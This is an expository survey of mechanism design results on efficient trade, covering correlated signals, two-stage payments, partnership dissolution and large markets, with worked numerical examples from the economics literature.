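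Kosenok and Severinov call the general requirement identifiability. The distribution of the agents' information is identifiable if, whenever the pattern of reports differs from the one honest agents would produce, at least one agent makes a report whose place in the pattern that agent's lies alone cannot explain. The designer can safely give the fines to that agent. If this condition and Crémer and McLean's both hold, any decision rule with non-negative expected total value is compatible with honest reporting, voluntary participation and a budget that balances in every case. The designer can also divide the gains among the agents in any way. If either condition fails, then for some valuation functions no efficient mechanism meets these requirements.

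With two agents, only independent distributions are identifiable, and these violate Crémer and McLean's condition. With three or more agents, almost all distributions are identifiable, unless there are exactly three agents with two signals each, in which case 87.5% are identifiable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (2004), applies the theorem to a public good for four people. Suppose each person values the good at 2 or 10 with equal probability, and it costs 31, so it is worth providing if at least three people value it at 10. If values are independent, a person who values the good at 10 can claim 2 and still get it one time in eight, so the four people's expected rents total at least 2, while the expected gains are only about 0.81. But if the probability that all four values are the same rises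 even slightly, and the probability of every other combination falls, the good can be provided efficiently with a balanced budget and voluntary participation.

### Limited wealth and risk aversion

The trade-off between efficiency and rents is severe when signals are independent but disappears as soon as they are even slightly correlated. It is hard to believe that a tiny correlation could make such a difference in practice, and *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* describes this lack of continuity as a standard criticism of the approach.

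The jump depends on unlimited stakes. If a company can pay at most 10, the most a liar can lose on average is 5.7 when the probability of a match is 0.7, but only 0.4 when it is 0.51, so weak correlation helps only a little. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Jacques Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or are risk-averse. Risk-averse agents must be compensated for taking a bet that only breaks even on average. For the bets in the table, the standard deviation rises from 4.6 when the probability of a match is 0.7 to about 100 when it is 0.51.

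High stakes also magnify the effect of any mistake about beliefs. If the true probability of a match is 0.01 lower than the designer thinks, an honest agent loses 0.1 on average on the first bet in the table and 20 on the last. An agent who knows this may refuse to take part. The bets are therefore most useful when the correlation is strong and the designer knows it well.

### Do beliefs reveal values?

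Zvika Neeman raised a different objection, which applies even if agents have unlimited wealth. Bets can separate two types of an agent only if those types have different beliefs about the other agents. Suppose two types of a company have the same test result but different drilling costs, and these costs are unrelated to anything its rival knows. Both types have the same beliefs about the rival's report, so every bet is worth the same to both. No bet can take away the rent that the company earns from its private cost.

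Kosenok and Severinov acknowledge that their approach assumes an agent's values and beliefs correspond one-to-one. They argue that this is reasonable in many important cases, such as when a firm's estimate of a mineral deposit determines both its expected profits and its beliefs about its competitors. But firms usually also know things about themselves that don't affect their beliefs about their competitors.

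This matters less in an auction than in trade between a buyer and a seller. In an auction, VCG payments can deal with the private costs once bets have revealed the test results, so efficiency is still possible even if the seller can't capture all the gains. When a buyer and a seller trade, rents from unrelated private costs can still exceed the gains from trade.

Economists have also disagreed about which case is typical. For a fixed, finite number of types, almost every probability distribution satisfies Crémer and McLean's condition. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, object that such a family is not closed under mixing. Suppose beliefs reveal values under distribution A but not under distribution B. A mixture with 99% weight on A and 1% on B still contains B's types, so full extraction fails. If a family contains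 all such mixtures and at least one distribution like B, extraction fails for almost all of its members.

Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong reach the opposite conclusion in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (2013). They also allow any number of types, but they define "typical" by which distributions are close to each other instead of by mixing. Distributions that allow full extraction are typical in this sense. The proof relies on Crémer and McLean's mechanisms continuing to work well after small changes in the distribution. The two results can both be right, as in the mixture above, where the seller fails to capture everything but may lose very little. The size of the remaining rents depends on how much of what real bidders know is unrelated to their rivals' information, which neither result measures.

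Beliefs may also depend on what agents do before the mechanism starts. *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions* (Obara 2003) lets agents take hidden actions that affect the distribution of their signals, as when a company decides how carefully to test a tract. The result that full extraction is possible for almost all distributions then no longer holds.

### Walking away after the outcome

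A mechanism can satisfy interim individual rationality and still leave an agent wanting to walk away after it loses a bet. In the trading example with a match probability of 0.55, a seller with value 80 must pay 27.5 when the buyer reports 20, even though there is no sale. If the seller can refuse to pay, the bet no longer deters lies, and a seller with value 0 again needs a rent of 36. Efficient trade is then possible only if the probability of a match is at least 0.6. A deposit paid in advance would prevent such refusals, but only if the traders can afford it and have no legal right to get it back.

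In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (2009), Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel studied such rights for parties who can always fall back on a privately known outside option and who receive no outside subsidy. Some inefficiency is unavoidable for virtually all distributions, whatever the correlation, if the gains from agreement can be arbitrarily small for every value of either party's outside option. The trading example can avoid this inefficiency at a match probability of 0.6 or more because every worthwhile trade there creates a gain of at least 20. In *Ex-Post Individually Rational, Budget-Balanced Mechanisms* (2010), Severinov and Song developed an algorithm that determines whether a given decision rule can be implemented when agents can walk away and the budget must balance.

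### When small rewards are enough

The auction in McLean and Postlewaite (2003), *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions*, avoids large stakes and doesn't charge losing bidders. The designer aims only for efficiency, without trying to capture all the gains, and uses rewards instead of fines.

In the main example, three companies compete for a tract that contains either a small or a large amount of oil, with equal probability. Each company knows its own drilling cost, which is unrelated to the others' information, and has run a test that is right with probability ρ. The designer collects all three test results, uses them to calculate the expected amount of oil, and holds a Vickrey auction based on the resulting values. Any company whose reported test result agrees with the majority also receives a small reward.

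Without the reward, a company with a high result might report a low one to reduce the price it pays if it wins. Suppose the large amount of oil is worth 100 more than the small amount and ρ = 0.99. If the other two companies also have high results, one false report lowers the estimated value of the oil by only 1. It lowers the estimate by 98 only if the other two have one high and one low result, which happens 2% of the time. A false report can therefore gain the company at most 2.9 on average. But it cuts the company's chance of being in the majority from 99% to 3%, so a reward of 3.1 is enough to keep it honest. If ρ = 0.9, the necessary reward is about 35.

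In this example, each company has accurate information but adds little to what the other two already know. McLean and Postlewaite call such agents informationally small. Formally, an agent's informational size is the smallest ε such that, whatever its signal, the agent assigns a probability of at most ε to a false report changing the estimated probabilities by more than ε.

The rewards are small only if an agent's informational size is small compared with how much its beliefs change with its signal. If ρ = 0.51, each company is informationally small because its report has little effect on the estimate, but it also learns almost nothing from its own result about what its rivals will report. A liar is then nearly as likely to be in the majority as an honest company, and the same calculation gives a reward of about 5,000.

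The method doesn't require single crossing, and signals can have several dimensions. Honest bidders never lose by taking part, so they have no reason to walk away afterwards. *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2013) extends the method from auctions to general decisions. It also shows that honesty is approximately ex post incentive compatible: even if an agent knew the others' signals, it would only rarely gain much by lying. As more agents receive independent noisy signals about the same unknown fact, informational size shrinks so fast that even the total of all the rewards approaches zero.

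Honest reporting is still only one of the equilibria. In another, all three companies always report a low result, so each is in the majority and collects the reward, and the designer learns nothing about the oil.

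## Can payments made after the outcome is observed restore efficiency?

Every mechanism discussed so far settles all payments before anyone learns what the outcome was worth. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that the impossibility result for multi-dimensional signals depends on this timing. If agents can observe their own payoffs before the final payments, an efficient mechanism exists however many numbers a signal contains, even if signals are independent across agents.

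### Reporting twice

In Mezzetti's mechanism, agents first report their signals, and the rules choose the outcome k with the highest total value according to those reports. Each agent then observes its own payoff from k and reports that too. Finally, agent *i* receives

tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ − hᵢ,

where uⱼ is the payoff that agent *j* reports and hᵢ is a charge that *i*'s own reports cannot affect.

Agent *i*'s payoff report appears only in the other agents' payments, so *i* cannot gain by misstating it. Now consider *i*'s first report, and suppose that everyone else is honest both times. If *i* reports rᵢ, it ends up with

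vᵢ(k(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ), s) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(k(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ), s) − hᵢ.

Apart from the charge, this is the total value of the chosen outcome at the true signals s. If the report is honest, the rules select the outcome that maximizes this total, so no other report can do better.

The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions in a signal or on the agents' beliefs, so honesty is an ex post equilibrium. As *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes, honesty is not a dominant strategy, because an agent can still gain by lying when another agent is lying.

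In the pipeline example, VCG payments failed because company 2's value had to be calculated from scores that only company 1 knew. Under Mezzetti's mechanism, company 2 uses the pipeline and reports what it earned, and company 1 receives that amount. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, route A brings company 1 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, and route B brings it 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Company 1 now chooses route B, which is efficient, although route A is worth more to it directly.

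The assumption that Mezzetti drops is that agents cannot observe their payoffs before the final payments. Jehiel and Moldovanu's proof relied on it implicitly, by treating an agent's expected payment as a term that depends only on its report. The payment now also depends on the agent's true signal, because that signal affects what the others earn. A small rise in sₖ therefore raises agent *i*'s payoff at the rate Aₖqₖ, which counts the effect on everyone, instead of aₖᵢqₖ. The requirement that the cross-derivatives be equal becomes

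Aₖ ∂qₖ/∂sₘ = Aₘ ∂qₘ/∂sₖ.

An efficient mechanism always satisfies this, since both sides equal −AₖAₘT.

### Selling an oil field

Zik's *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities* describes a government that can drill an oil field itself or sell it to a company. Only the company knows how much oil there is and how hard the ground is, and both facts also affect what the government would earn by keeping the field. Suppose two cases are equally likely, and the government's heavier rigs work better in hard rock.

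| Type of field | Value to the company | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Much oil under hard rock | 65 | 80 |
| Less oil under soft rock | 60 | 30 |

The government should keep the hard-rock field and sell the soft-rock one. A one-stage mechanism cannot achieve this, because the company is willing to pay 5 more for the hard-rock field. It would therefore accept any terms for the hard-rock field that it would accept for the soft-rock one.

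A two-stage mechanism can charge the company a fixed 58 whatever it reports. If the company reports soft rock, it gets the field. If it reports hard rock, the government drills and reports its earnings, and the company receives that amount. When the rock is hard, an honest report earns the company 80 − 58 = 22, while claiming soft rock would earn it only 65 − 58 = 7. When the rock is soft, an honest report earns it 60 − 58 = 2, while claiming hard rock would lose it 28, because the government would earn and report only 30.

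The government receives 58 when it sells. When it keeps the field, it pays out 22, which is the 80 implied by the company's first report minus the charge of 58. It therefore ends up with 58 either way, compared with an average of 55 if it always kept the field. Both sides would accept any charge between 55 and 60.

### The second report

The government's payment of 22 depends on the company's report, not on the government's own. If it depended on the government's own report, the government would claim to have earned less. Since it does not, the government is indifferent about its second report, so honesty is only weakly optimal. Only the rules stop it from reporting carelessly, or from agreeing with the company to report earnings of 1,000 and share the extra 920, which an outsider would have to pay.

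*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) addresses this indifference with a penalty that makes an honest second report strictly better. It applies the two-stage method to a repeated problem in which agents' types change over time, so today's efficient choice also depends on how those types are likely to change.

For the oil field, one such penalty would be a fine on the government if its reported earnings differ from those implied by the company's first report. If the company has been honest, the government then strictly prefers to be honest too. But if the company has falsely claimed hard rock, the government earns 30 and can avoid the fine by reporting 80, which hides the lie and gives the company 22. Honesty is still each side's best response to an honest partner, but the company is deterred from lying only if it expects the government to report truthfully and pay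 the fine.

### Late, invisible or unpaid

Zik points out that payoffs often arrive long after the allocation, which makes it impractical to base payments on them. It may take decades to learn what an oil field is worth. Some payoffs never become clear. Kunimoto and Zhang give the example of an artwork whose value to its owner depends on how much other people appreciate it, so the owner learns little about that value from having it at home.

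The parties must also be able and willing to pay when payment is due. A company that lied about the soft-rock field would owe 28 and have no field, so it might prefer to go bankrupt. A deposit would help, but the company might have to leave it untouched for years.

Kunimoto and Zhang reply that payoffs sometimes do become known in time. They give the example of an employer who learns how good a worker is after hiring them and can then upgrade the contract, and they count the university tenure track as a two-stage mechanism of this sort. They also stress that their question is mainly theoretical. If even two-stage mechanisms cannot make trade efficient, more realistic ones are very unlikely to.

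### Selling before the buyer knows everything

Zik's own solution needs no payments based on realized payoffs, but the buyer's information must arrive in stages. In his main example, a government considers selling a plant to a company that would become a monopolist. One test reveals the company's marginal cost and another its fixed cost. A low marginal cost also benefits consumers because it leads the monopolist to charge less, while the fixed cost affects only the company's profit.

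Suppose the first test gives a score m between 0 and ½, and the second gives a score f uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning lower costs. The plant is worth m + f to the company, its customers gain a further m, and keeping the plant is worth 1 to society. A sale is therefore efficient if 2m + f is above 1. If the company already knows both scores, it cares only about m + f, so it is keener to buy when m = 0.1 and f = 0.7, when the government should keep the plant, than when m = 0.4 and f = 0.3, when the government should sell.

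The government can instead offer a menu of options after the first test. For a fee of m², the company gets the right to buy the plant later at a price of 1 − m. A company with m = 0.4 pays 0.16 for the right to buy at 0.6, and buys if f turns out above 0.2, which is exactly when a sale is efficient. A company with m = 0.1 pays 0.01 for the right to buy at 0.9.

Each company prefers the option meant for it. A company with a true score of m earns an average profit of ½(m + m′)² − m′² from the option meant for a score of m′, and this profit is highest at m′ = m. A company with a low marginal cost is more likely to use its option, so it is willing to pay more up front for a lower price.

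The order of the tests matters. Zik shows that this works when the ratio of a signal's effect on total value to its effect on the buyer's own value is higher for the first signal than for the second. If the company learned its fixed cost first, the government could do no better than if the company knew everything from the start.

With several buyers, Zik finds that sequential mechanisms can be efficient for a positive-measure set of valuation functions, so efficiency is no longer generically impossible. These mechanisms can also improve on Bikhchandani's rule for private goods. But the seller must be able to start the sale before the buyers have all their information, and many sellers cannot control when buyers get it.

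### Trade when one side is informed

In bilateral trade, a two-stage mechanism must also balance the budget and make both traders willing to take part. Mezzetti's mechanism can balance the budget if its charges follow d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's method, but honesty is then best only on average, and the budget balances only when everyone is honest. If the company in the oil-field sale had falsely reported hard rock, the government would have paid 22 and the company 28, leaving 50 for an outsider to take.

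Participation is not a problem if only the seller has private information. Kunimoto and Zhang's 2019 slides use an example from Myerson's textbook in which a good is worth 40 to its seller and 50 to the buyer with probability 0.2, and otherwise 20 to the seller and 30 to the buyer. Trade is always efficient, but a one-stage mechanism would need a price of at least 40 to attract both types of seller, and the good is worth only 34 to the buyer on average.

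In a two-stage mechanism, the seller can receive the value that the buyer reports after using the good, minus 5, while the buyer pays the value implied by the seller's earlier report, minus 5. If the seller is honest, the price is 45 when the good is worth 50 to the buyer and 25 when it is worth 30, and each side gains 5. A seller who exaggerates the value of a good worth 30 gains nothing, because the buyer will report 30 and the seller will still receive 25.

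A seller who lies loses nothing either. Mezzetti's "shoot-the-liar" mechanism fines a seller whose claim the buyer's experience contradicts, which gives sellers a stronger reason to be honest. Kunimoto and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient bilateral trade via two-stage mechanisms*, show that both mechanisms make trade efficient and voluntary when only the seller is informed. This is possible because the rules can give the seller the entire value of the efficient outcome, which is never less than the seller's own value for the good, and leave the buyer no worse off than without trade.

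Adding a second report removes the lemons problem for the car that is worth q to its seller and 1.5q to the buyer. The seller states q, the buyer pays up to 1.5q and drives the car, and the seller pays a fine if the car is worse than claimed. Every car sells, whereas none would without the second report.

The same method fails if the *buyer* is the one who knows q. After selling the car, the seller learns nothing more about it, so nobody can contradict a buyer who calls it worthless. The mechanism can come close to efficiency by making the seller keep the car one time in a hundred. The seller then discovers q and can expose a false report. A fine of 150 deters any lie, and the traders get 99% of the gains from trade, but the fine is a hundred times the value of the best car.

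Sellers can also use second reports to increase their revenue. In a companion paper, Mezzetti (2007) gives conditions under which an uninformed seller can take all or almost all of the surplus from informed buyers.

### Trade when both sides are informed

In the uniform example, the object is worth b + gs to the buyer and s + gb to the seller, with g between 0 and 1. Kunimoto and Zhang prove that Mezzetti's original mechanism never satisfies both traders' participation constraints here. Their formula for the shortfall simplifies to (1 + 2g)/6, which is more than the subsidy of (1 + g)/6 that a one-stage mechanism needs. The original mechanism rewards the buyer for a high signal even when there is no sale, because that signal raises the object's value to the seller, who keeps it.

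Fines work better. In the 2020 version of their paper, Kunimoto and Zhang propose a mechanism in which the buyer pays the full value implied by both traders' reports if they trade, and nobody pays at this stage if they don't. Whoever ends up with the object then reports what it is worth to them. If that contradicts the first reports, the other trader pays a fine.

Suppose a buyer with a signal of 0.8 reports 0.6 to lower the price. The buyer then gets the object 60% of the time and saves 0.2 each time, for an average gain of 0.12. The other 40% of the time, the seller keeps the object, finds it more valuable than the reports implied, and exposes the lie. A fine of 1 therefore costs the buyer 0.4 on average, and the same fine deters every other lie by the buyer. The seller receives the whole gain from trade and has no reason to lie. For g = 0.5, this mechanism achieves all the gains from trade,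 while one-stage mechanisms achieve only half.

The mechanism works for any positive g but not for g = 0, when values are private. In that case, neither trader's payoff reveals anything about the other's signal, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies. When g = 0.001, the seller would have to notice that the object is worth 0.0002 more than the buyer's report implied. The jump to full efficiency therefore depends on traders measuring their payoffs perfectly, much as the results on correlated signals depended on unlimited stakes.

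The two traders' values may also depend to different degrees on each other's signals. Let the object be worth b + g₂s to the buyer and s + g₁b to the seller. If g₂ is no higher than g₁, every buyer type, except possibly the highest, has some chance of not trading, so the fines still work. If g₂ is higher, efficiency requires buyers with signals above b* = (1 − g₂)/(1 − g₁) to always buy. The seller then never keeps the object, so he cannot expose a buyer who falsely reports another signal above b*. These buyers must all expect to pay the same amount, which leaves each a rent of b − b*.

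Efficient trade under this mechanism requires the gains from trade to cover those rents. Kunimoto and Zhang give one case on each side of the line:

| g₁ (seller) | g₂ (buyer) | b* | Gains from trade | Buyer's average rent | Do the gains cover the rent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.146 | 0.031 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.40 | 0.163 | 0.180 | No |

When the gains are too small, the seller would rather keep the object than take part. Kunimoto and Zhang tested a grid of weights and found no failures when g₂ was 0.77 or less. Above that level, the mechanism fails only for a middle range of g₁.

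Even when the mechanism works, the buyer may regret taking part. With weights of 1/3 and 1/2, a buyer whose signal is above 0.75 gets the object free if s = 0 but pays 1.75 if s = 1, even though the object is then worth at most 1.5 to the buyer. So although the mechanism satisfies interim individual rationality, the buyer must not be able to back out after learning the price.

Kunimoto and Zhang (2026) present an "approximate shoot-the-liar" mechanism, which makes trade voluntary and approximately efficient under a condition on how the two values depend on the signals. They characterize exact efficiency separately. Efficient trade is sometimes possible even when the fines fail. In an example from the 2019 slides, with g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = 3, the buyer's value is never below the seller's, and every type of both traders would accept a fixed price of 1.25, which requires no second report.

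## Do shared ownership and larger markets make efficient trade possible?

In every bilateral example so far, one side owned the whole object at the start. The seller could only sell and the buyer could only buy, so each knew which way to misstate its value. Two co-owners of a business may not know which of them will buy the other out. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, showed that this uncertainty can make trade fully efficient, even with independent private values and no outside money.

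### Partners who may buy or sell

Suppose partner 1 owns a share r of a company and partner 2 owns the remaining 1 − r. Each privately knows what the whole company is worth to it, and the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A partner that refuses to take part keeps its share, which is worth r times its value for partner 1 and (1 − r) times its value for partner 2. Efficiency requires the partner with the higher value to end up owning the whole company.

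Under an efficient rule, a partner with value v gets the company with probability v, so by the usual rent formula its expected payoff rises with its value at rate v. The share that partner 1 gives up by taking part also becomes more valuable as v rises, at rate r. Partner 1's gain from taking part therefore changes at rate v − r, so it falls until v reaches r and rises from there. The worst-off type is between the extremes, at v = r. This partner expects to end up with exactly as much of the company as it already owns, so it has no reason to exaggerate or understate its value.

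A partner with value v needs a rent of (v − r)²/2 over the worst-off type. The average is half of 1/12 + (r − ½)², where 1/12 is the variance of v. Partner 2's average rent is the same, so the two together need

1/12 + (r − ½)².

The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and the company is worth 1/2 on average under joint ownership, so dissolving the partnership gains 1/6 on average. These gains cover the rents if (r − 1/2)² is at most 1/12, that is, if r is between about 0.21 and 0.79. With r = 1, the rents are 1/3 and exceed the gains by 1/6, the same shortfall as in the single-owner case.

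With n partners and uniform values, the same steps give the condition

Σ rᵢ^(n/(n−1)) ≤ n/(n + 1).

The largest share one partner can hold rises slowly, from 79% with two partners to 82% with 20 and 88% with 200. Cramton and colleagues prove that when all partners' values come from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, equal shares always allow an efficient dissolution and sole ownership never does.

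This is an argument against handing out public assets by lottery, as the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to do with mobile telephone licences. Each of n applicants in effect owns 1/n of a licence before the draw, but afterwards one applicant owns the whole licence, so resale can't be fully efficient. The applicants would do better to pool their applications, win for certain, and then dissolve the partnership.

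### Rules for a buyout

Many partnership contracts say that one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. If the partners have equal shares and their values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a partner who values the company at 0.8 does best to name a price of 0.65 for the whole company. If the other partner values it at 0.7, he or she buys, and the company goes to the partner who values it less.

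Cramton and colleagues propose a sealed-bid game instead. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the company and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, each partner bids half the square of its value. Partners with values of 0.8 and 0.4 bid 0.32 and 0.08, so the first pays 0.24 for a half share worth 0.2 to the second. When the shares are unequal, the smaller shareholder first makes a fixed payment to the larger one, which is 0.1 for a 70–30 split.

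The loser may regret taking part. If the values are 0.8 and 0.79, the bids are almost equal, and the second partner gives up a half share worth 0.395 for 0.008. *On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality* (Galavotti, Muto and Oyama, 2008) gives payments that avoid this when the shares are equal. In the uniform case, if x is the higher value and y the lower one, the price of the whole company is x − (x² − y²)/2, and the winner pays half of it. This price always lies between y and x, so neither partner regrets the deal. In the example it is 0.792, and the loser receives 0.396.

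### When each partner's signal matters to the other

Now suppose, as in the earlier buyer-seller example, that the company is worth to each partner their own signal plus g times the other's. The gains again fall to (1 − g)/6, and the rents again stay the same. Efficient dissolution therefore requires (r − ½)² to be at most (1 − 2g)/12.

| g | Gains from dissolution | Shares r that allow efficiency |
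|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.333 | any |
| −0.5 | 0.250 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | only 0.50 |
| above 0.5 | below 0.083 | none |

Galavotti and colleagues explain the effect of a positive g as a winner's curse combined with a loser's curse. Suppose g = 0.5 and a partner with a signal of 0.5 expects the company to be worth 0.75. If they win, the other partner's signal was below 0.5, and the company is worth only 0.625 on average. If they lose, the other partner's signal was above 0.5, and the company they gave up was worth 0.875 on average. Both outcomes are bad news for the partner when g is positive and good news when it is negative.

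The cutoff of ½ is specific to the uniform distribution. Let F be the distribution of each partner's signal and m its median. With equal shares, the gains exceed the rents by

∫ F² dt (below m) + ∫ (1 − F)² dt (above m) − g ∫ F(1 − F) dt.

This is positive for every F if g is zero or negative, but for any positive g, some F makes it negative. For example, suppose that signals are very close to ½ with probability 0.8, and otherwise very close to 0 or 1 with equal chance. The first two integrals add up to about 0.01, and the third is about 0.09, so equal shares fail once g is above 1/9. Making extreme signals rarer brings this cutoff arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all the gains then come when one partner has an extreme signal, and that partner's rent uses up most of those gains.

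Fieseler and colleagues studied any number of symmetric partners whose values are sums of separate terms for each signal. They proved that equal shares allow efficient dissolution for every distribution of signals if a partner's value doesn't rise with the other partners' signals. If it does rise, even slightly, efficient dissolution is impossible for some distributions. When values don't rise with others' signals, Galavotti, Muto and Oyama's payments also ensure that no partner with an equal share regrets taking part.

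Simple auctions have the same participation problem. Kittsteiner (2001), in *Partnerships and double auctions with interdependent valuations*, studied a double auction in which both partners bid and the higher bidder buys the other out. This auction still gives the company to the right partner when values are interdependent, but partners may refuse to participate if the common part of their values is large.

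### When only one partner is informed

With private values, the main obstacle to an efficient buyout is that one partner owns too much. In *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, Moldovanu concludes that with interdependent values, differences in what the partners know also matter greatly. Sharing ownership can even make an efficient buyout harder if only one partner is informed.

*Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values* (Jehiel and Pauzner, 2004) considers a start-up owned by an inventor and a venture capital fund. Only the inventor knows how well the project is going. Suppose the company is worth w to the inventor and 0.3 + 0.5w to the fund, with w uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The inventor should own it if w is above 0.6, and the fund otherwise.

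Unlike the partners in the earlier examples, the inventor always knows whether it will be buying or selling. It sells its share if w is below 0.6 and buys the fund's share if w is above 0.6, and its gain shrinks as w approaches 0.6 from either side. The worst-off type is therefore w = 0.6 however the shares are divided, the price for the whole company has to be 0.6, and shared ownership no longer reduces the rent.

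At that price, the fund loses on every trade, because the inventor sells only when the company is worth less than 0.6 to the fund and buys only when it is worth more. The subsidy needed is an average of the fund's losses on the two kinds of trade, weighted by the ownership shares, so it is lowest when one side owns everything.

| Inventor's share | Subsidy for full efficiency | Value lost without a subsidy |
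|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.0044 |
| ½ | 0.065 | 0.0072 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.0100 |

Without a subsidy, the second-best rule leaves the shares unchanged when w is between 0.40 and 0.73, where the two sides' values are closest. In this example, the partners should therefore sell the whole company to the fund before the inventor learns w. Jehiel and Pauzner show that such an early sale can raise total value in a wide class of cases, though the better single owner is not always the one with the higher expected value. Even tossing a coin for full ownership at the start does as well here as keeping equal shares.

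The result requires the fund's value to rise with w. If the value falls with w, any division of shares allows efficiency. The result also assumes that half of a company is worth half as much as the whole. If part-owners invest too little or can't run the company properly, buying one of them out creates extra value, which can pay for the rents and make shared ownership better again.

### Choosing the starting point

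If both partners are informed but differ in other ways, equal shares may not be the right choice. Suppose values are private, with partner 1's uniform between 0 and 1 and partner 2's uniform between 0 and 4. With equal shares, the rents average 0.83 and the gains only 0.79, so efficient dissolution is impossible.

In *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, Segal and Whinston (2011) choose better shares by starting each partner with the share it can expect to have under the efficient decision. In the example, partner 2 has the higher value seven times out of eight, so it should start with 7/8 of the company. The rents then average 0.18, less than the average gains of 0.23.

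To see why this works, suppose a partner ignores its true value and reports one drawn at random from the distribution of its possible values. It then gets the company exactly as often as its average type does, and fixed side payments can make its average payment zero. The partner values this outcome as much as its starting share. Honest reporting must be at least as good, so no type loses by taking part.

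The argument requires independent signals and does not extend to all interdependent values. A partner who reports at random tends to win when the other's signal is low. If g is positive, the company is then worth less than usual, so random reporting is worse than keeping the starting share. If g is negative, random reporting is better. Segal and Whinston cover interdependent values that satisfy a condition they call congruence. They also extend the method from shares to other decisions, provided total surplus is convex in the decision.

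Their starting point is sufficient but not necessary, as the wide range of workable shares in the uniform case already showed.

### Trading two assets

Dividing ownership can also mean giving each party a different asset. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two agents who each know how much they value asset A, asset B, and both together. Values are private. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less.

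| | One agent owns both assets | Each agent owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | never efficient | efficient for some distributions |
| Substitutes | efficient for some distributions | never efficient |

Two agents each own one of two neighbouring plots of land. To either agent, a single plot is worth at most 1 on its own, while the pair is worth between 3 and 4. If both agents draw their value for the pair from the same distribution, they can treat the pair as a partnership with equal shares and dissolve it efficiently. Every type then gets at least half of its value for the pair. This is at least 1.5, which is more than its own plot could be worth to it. If one agent owns both plots instead, the problem is the same as selling a single object, because the pair should never be split.

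When the assets are substitutes and each agent owns one, the worst-off type values its own asset as highly as possible and the other asset at nothing. Each agent therefore needs as much compensation as a sole owner would, and the gains from trade never cover this. If the two assets are identical, however, an agent who values its own asset highly also values the other one. The worst-off type then has an intermediate value again, and efficient trade is again possible for some distributions.

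The table's positive result for substitutes with one owner requires that owning both assets can be worse than owning one, as with patents that carry maintenance fees. The owner is then glad to give one up. Figueroa and Skreta acknowledge that the result disappears if an owner can discard an unwanted asset at no cost.

### Adding more traders

In a large market, each trader has little influence on the price and so little reason to misstate its value. In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and everyone trades at a single price that equates supply and demand. Suppose there are m buyers and m sellers with independent private values, each trading at most one unit. A trader's offer affects the price only if it is one of the offers next to the price, which happens with probability of about 1/m. Traders therefore misstate their values by an amount proportional to 1/m.

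This shading can prevent a trade only between people whose values are within about 1/m of the price. On average, there are a few such people, however large the market is. The market loses a few deals worth about 1/m each, while the total gains grow in proportion to m, so the share of the gains lost is proportional to 1/m². Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams proved this in 1994, and Satterthwaite and Williams later showed that no other plausible mechanism makes this share shrink faster in the worst case.

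Inefficiency is small even in modest markets. In the uniform case, one buyer and one seller can achieve 84% of the gains from trade. According to Cramton and colleagues, Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite found that six traders on each side can achieve 99.31%. If each trader can buy several units, full efficiency is possible in the uniform case with just two owners and two buyers, because a trader who owns half of the supply may end up buying the other half.

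Preston McAfee proposed a rule in 1992 that requires no knowledge of the distributions. In its simplest form, it cancels the least valuable deal and uses the two values in that deal as prices. Suppose buyers' values are 90, 70 and 60, and sellers' are 20, 40 and 50. The buyer with value 60 and the seller with value 50 don't trade. The other buyers pay 60 each, the other sellers receive 50 each, and the market operator keeps 20. Nobody who trades can change their own price, so reporting values honestly is a dominant strategy. The rule achieves 100 of the possible 110 in gains, and the cancelled deal accounts for a smaller share of the gains as the market grows.

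Martin Cripps and Jeroen Swinkels extended the results on double auctions in 2006. They kept private values but allowed them to be correlated and to come from different distributions, as long as each trader's value is at least slightly independent of the others. They found that in every equilibrium with trade, inefficiency vanishes at a rate close to 1/m² as the market grows.

Philip Reny and Motty Perry addressed interdependent values in the same year. In their model, a unit's value to a trader depends on the trader's own signal and on an unknown state that affects everyone, such as the size of an oil field in which each traded share gives an equal stake. Each signal is a single number that also carries information about the state. With enough traders and small enough price steps, the double auction has an equilibrium that is almost efficient, and its price reveals the state almost exactly.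 Unlike Cripps and Swinkels, they do not show that every equilibrium of interest is almost efficient.

A large market helps here because many traders each hold a small piece of the same information. It does not solve Akerlof's problem, in which only the seller knows a car's quality, because traders learn nothing about one car when more cars and buyers enter the market.

### Why larger groups make public goods harder

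However, a larger group makes efficiency harder to achieve when everyone must share the cost of a single project. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, if values are independent and anyone can refuse to take part, the probability of providing a public good can fall to zero as the group grows, even when the good is almost certainly worth providing.

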